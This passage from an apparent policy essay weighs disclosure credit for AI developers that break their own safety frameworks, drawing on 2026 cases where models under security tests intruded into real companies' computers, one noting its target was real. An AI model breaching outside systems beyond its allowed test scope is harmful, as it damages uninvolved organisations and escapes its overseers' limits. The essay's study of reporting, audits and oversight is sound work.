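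It is harder to say when a company has discovered something that its own computers recorded. Anthropic had transcripts of the intrusions from April onward, and in some the model had written that its target was real, but apparently nobody read those passages until July. If unread records don't count as discovery, a developer can postpone its deadline by reading less, but if they do count, a developer with billions of test runs will often miss the deadline before anyone knows there is a problem. A program could avoid both results by requiring developers to review risky tests within a fixed period and counting the disclosure deadline from the end of that period at the latest.

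Accounts of Google's case differ on who found the intrusions. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the testing company Irregular alerted Google at the end of July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's statement that it detected them in July. Under EPA's rule, the 21-day deadline could have begun before Irregular told anyone at Google, because an outside agent's knowledge can start it.

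Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google said it had informed the three businesses and federal authorities, but gives no date for either notice. Under a disclosure program, Google's credit would depend on when it reported. If it reported to the right authority in early August, the newspaper's questions in September would not affect its credit. If it reported only after those questions, it was in much the same position as Extreme Networks, which told prosecutors about its illegal sales days before an article appeared. Google also argued that the intrusions did not warrant publication because they caused no harm. But EPA's policy makes the absence of serious harm a condition for credit, so harmless violations are among those it encourages companies to report.

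OpenAI would have missed EPA's 21-day disclosure deadline by at least eight days. Its security team had recorded the intrusion into an Australian Medicare statistics portal by August 12, and OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on September 10, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts." That explanation would rarely excuse a late report to EPA, which accepts disclosures of violations that "may have" occurred. The Justice Department might have been more lenient about a four-week delay, but it also encourages companies to report before they finish investigating. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to notify people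 even when it has only partial information.

OpenAI also used the wrong channel. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. The Justice Department's rule that a company must report to the appropriate office deals with this problem, provided the government has designated that office.

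The Australian government's response to OpenAI's email may discourage other developers from disclosing. Kwon agreed that the intrusion might never have been discovered without the email. Yet the prime minister publicly criticized OpenAI, and a government taskforce began considering whether OpenAI had committed a crime. OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by reporting sooner. But Australia had no program that set out what credit a company would get for a faster report, so another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI would have done better to say nothing.

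OpenAI has since set itself deadlines. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for publishing simple cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Both are shorter than EPA's 21 days. Complex cases, including many that affect outsiders, have no fixed deadline. The intrusion that OpenAI disclosed in July would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

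OpenAI said there was no industry-wide standard for such disclosures. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had already signed the EU's code of practice, which has its own reporting deadlines.

OpenAI calls its new reporting framework voluntary. If it wrote that framework's deadlines into the safety framework that California requires it to follow, missing one would probably be a legal violation. A developer therefore has a legal reason to keep its most specific promises in a separate document.

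### Whether anyone would find out

The strongest reason to doubt that disclosure credit would work for AI developers is that outsiders seldom notice their violations. The organizations that Anthropic was able to contact had not detected an intrusion into their own systems. When a developer leaves a test unfinished, there is no victim to complain, and inspectors can't see the lapse from outside.

There are few enough large AI developers that a state could examine all of them, whereas inspectors can visit only a small share of hazardous waste facilities each year. The state would need people who understood the developers' records, and the developers would have to keep those records accurately.

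Auditors could do much of this work. Brundage and colleagues propose outside audits that cover a company's models, its internal use of them, and its decision-making. They also discuss embedded auditors, who would have at least as much access to information as ordinary employees. American regulators already use this arrangement for the most important banks and nuclear power plants. An embedded auditor might have seen on March 2 that the 400 employees had access to an untested model.

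At the lower levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues consider feasible today, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. They would catch a careless breach by comparing two sets of records, but might miss one that managers had hidden by backdating the test.

Employees could expose a hidden breach. If 30 people know that the test was unfinished, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. The expected penalty for staying silent would then be $260,000 under California's cap, but as much as $156 million in the EU. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers, which would raise that chance.

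Internal reporting channels have a less certain effect on self-disclosure. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff raise concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation. An employee who trusts such a channel may see less need to go to the state. The company then learns about the breach sooner, but it also faces less risk of being reported if it keeps quiet.

Several proposals for AI "safe harbors" would protect outsiders who look for problems. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes legal protection for researchers who report flaws responsibly, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs programs that pay researchers to find software flaws, has drawn up a similar arrangement for AI research. Brundage and colleagues recommend carefully limited protection for auditors as well. These protections would not reduce a developer's penalty for breaking its framework. They could still encourage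 developers to report themselves by making violations more likely to be discovered, although researchers who test public models would not see an early internal deployment.

A disclosure by one developer may also expose others that use the same contractor. Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so each disclosure gave journalists a reason to question Irregular's other clients. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by the time Google confirmed its case, it was one of the only AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse. Developers therefore face some of the pressure that cartel members face to report before another does, even though the first developer to report gets no immunity.

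### Vague promises and trivial reports

A developer can avoid needing disclosure credit by promising very little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle," including after deployment. Deploying a model early would not violate that statement, though it might violate a firmer commitment elsewhere in the document.

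Disclosure credit could make developers' safety frameworks more specific or more vague. It reduces the penalty for accidentally breaking a specific promise, so developers may be more willing to make one. But a company that makes specific promises and reports every lapse will look less reliable than one with a vague framework and nothing to report. Customers and journalists might not realize that the second company has a clean record because its promises are vague.

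A discount for self-disclosure can't discourage vague safety frameworks, because a developer whose commitments are too vague to violate has no penalty to reduce. The state would have to require specific tests, or auditors would have to judge companies by more than their own commitments. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second approach and observe that existing rules contain few substantive standards to audit against.

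Developers might also report mostly trivial breaches, as companies did under EPA's policy. An AI developer might report that it had published a risk summary two days late, a lapse anyone could have seen, and say nothing about the unfinished test. There are too few developers for such reports to overwhelm a state office, but officials might take them as a sign of honesty and look less closely. A state could close minor cases automatically and make clear that reporting them earns no goodwill.

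Voluntary publication has a similar problem, since the company chooses what to publish. OpenAI released six reports with its new framework and warned readers not to treat them as evidence of how often its models misbehave.

Some people have proposed a broader reward, which would protect developers from liability if they take certain steps, such as submitting to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for shallow audits would make matters worse. They think the case for protection is strongest where users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best precautions could not have prevented. It would be hard to fit a developer that skipped its own test into that category.

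### Confidential reports on the aviation model

Other writers draw on aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses a reporting system for harmful AI events and cites aviation programs that offer confidentiality or limited immunity. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that EU aviation law combines mandatory reports with non-punitive treatment of the people who make them, and suggests a similar approach for serious incidents under the AI Act. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate AI incident reports from liability and set up independent investigators.

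The 2026 intrusions fit this model well. Anthropic's first incidents and Google's happened about a month apart, in tests built by the same contractor, after someone mistakenly left internet access open. In both companies' tests, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. A warning in April might have prevented the intrusions in May, much as United's warning about the approach to Dulles might have saved the TWA flight.

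But United's pilots knew at once that something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic did not find its incidents until July. Even with a promise of confidentiality, Anthropic could not have warned anyone in April unless someone had also read the transcripts. It began its review because OpenAI had published an account of its own case. A confidential program would have to circulate its lessons as quickly as publication did.

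Keeping reports anonymous would also be difficult. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative descriptions with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. If five developers filed a total of 20 reports a year across ten categories, each category would contain two on average, and people in the industry could probably guess who had filed them. Broader categories would make the developers harder to identify, but readers would learn less from the reports.

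The case for leniency is weaker for the early deployment than for the intrusions. Nobody gained from a test that reached the wrong company, so waiving the penalty would not tempt a developer to repeat it. But the developer that let 400 employees use an untested model gained seven weeks of work from it, just as an airline saves money by postponing inspections. A partial discount would suit the early deployment better, if the fine were large enough to still matter after the reduction.

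Some critics would rather make reporting mandatory. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and favored expanding US transparency laws, which he said did not cover the OpenAI incidents then in the news. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome the requirement.

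If the law required developers to report intrusions, reporting one would no longer be voluntary self-disclosure in the strict sense, though a government could still penalize prompt reporters less. The requirement would not cover the early deployment unless it also applied to broken promises that led to no incident. Otherwise, the developer would still decide whether to disclose such a broken promise.
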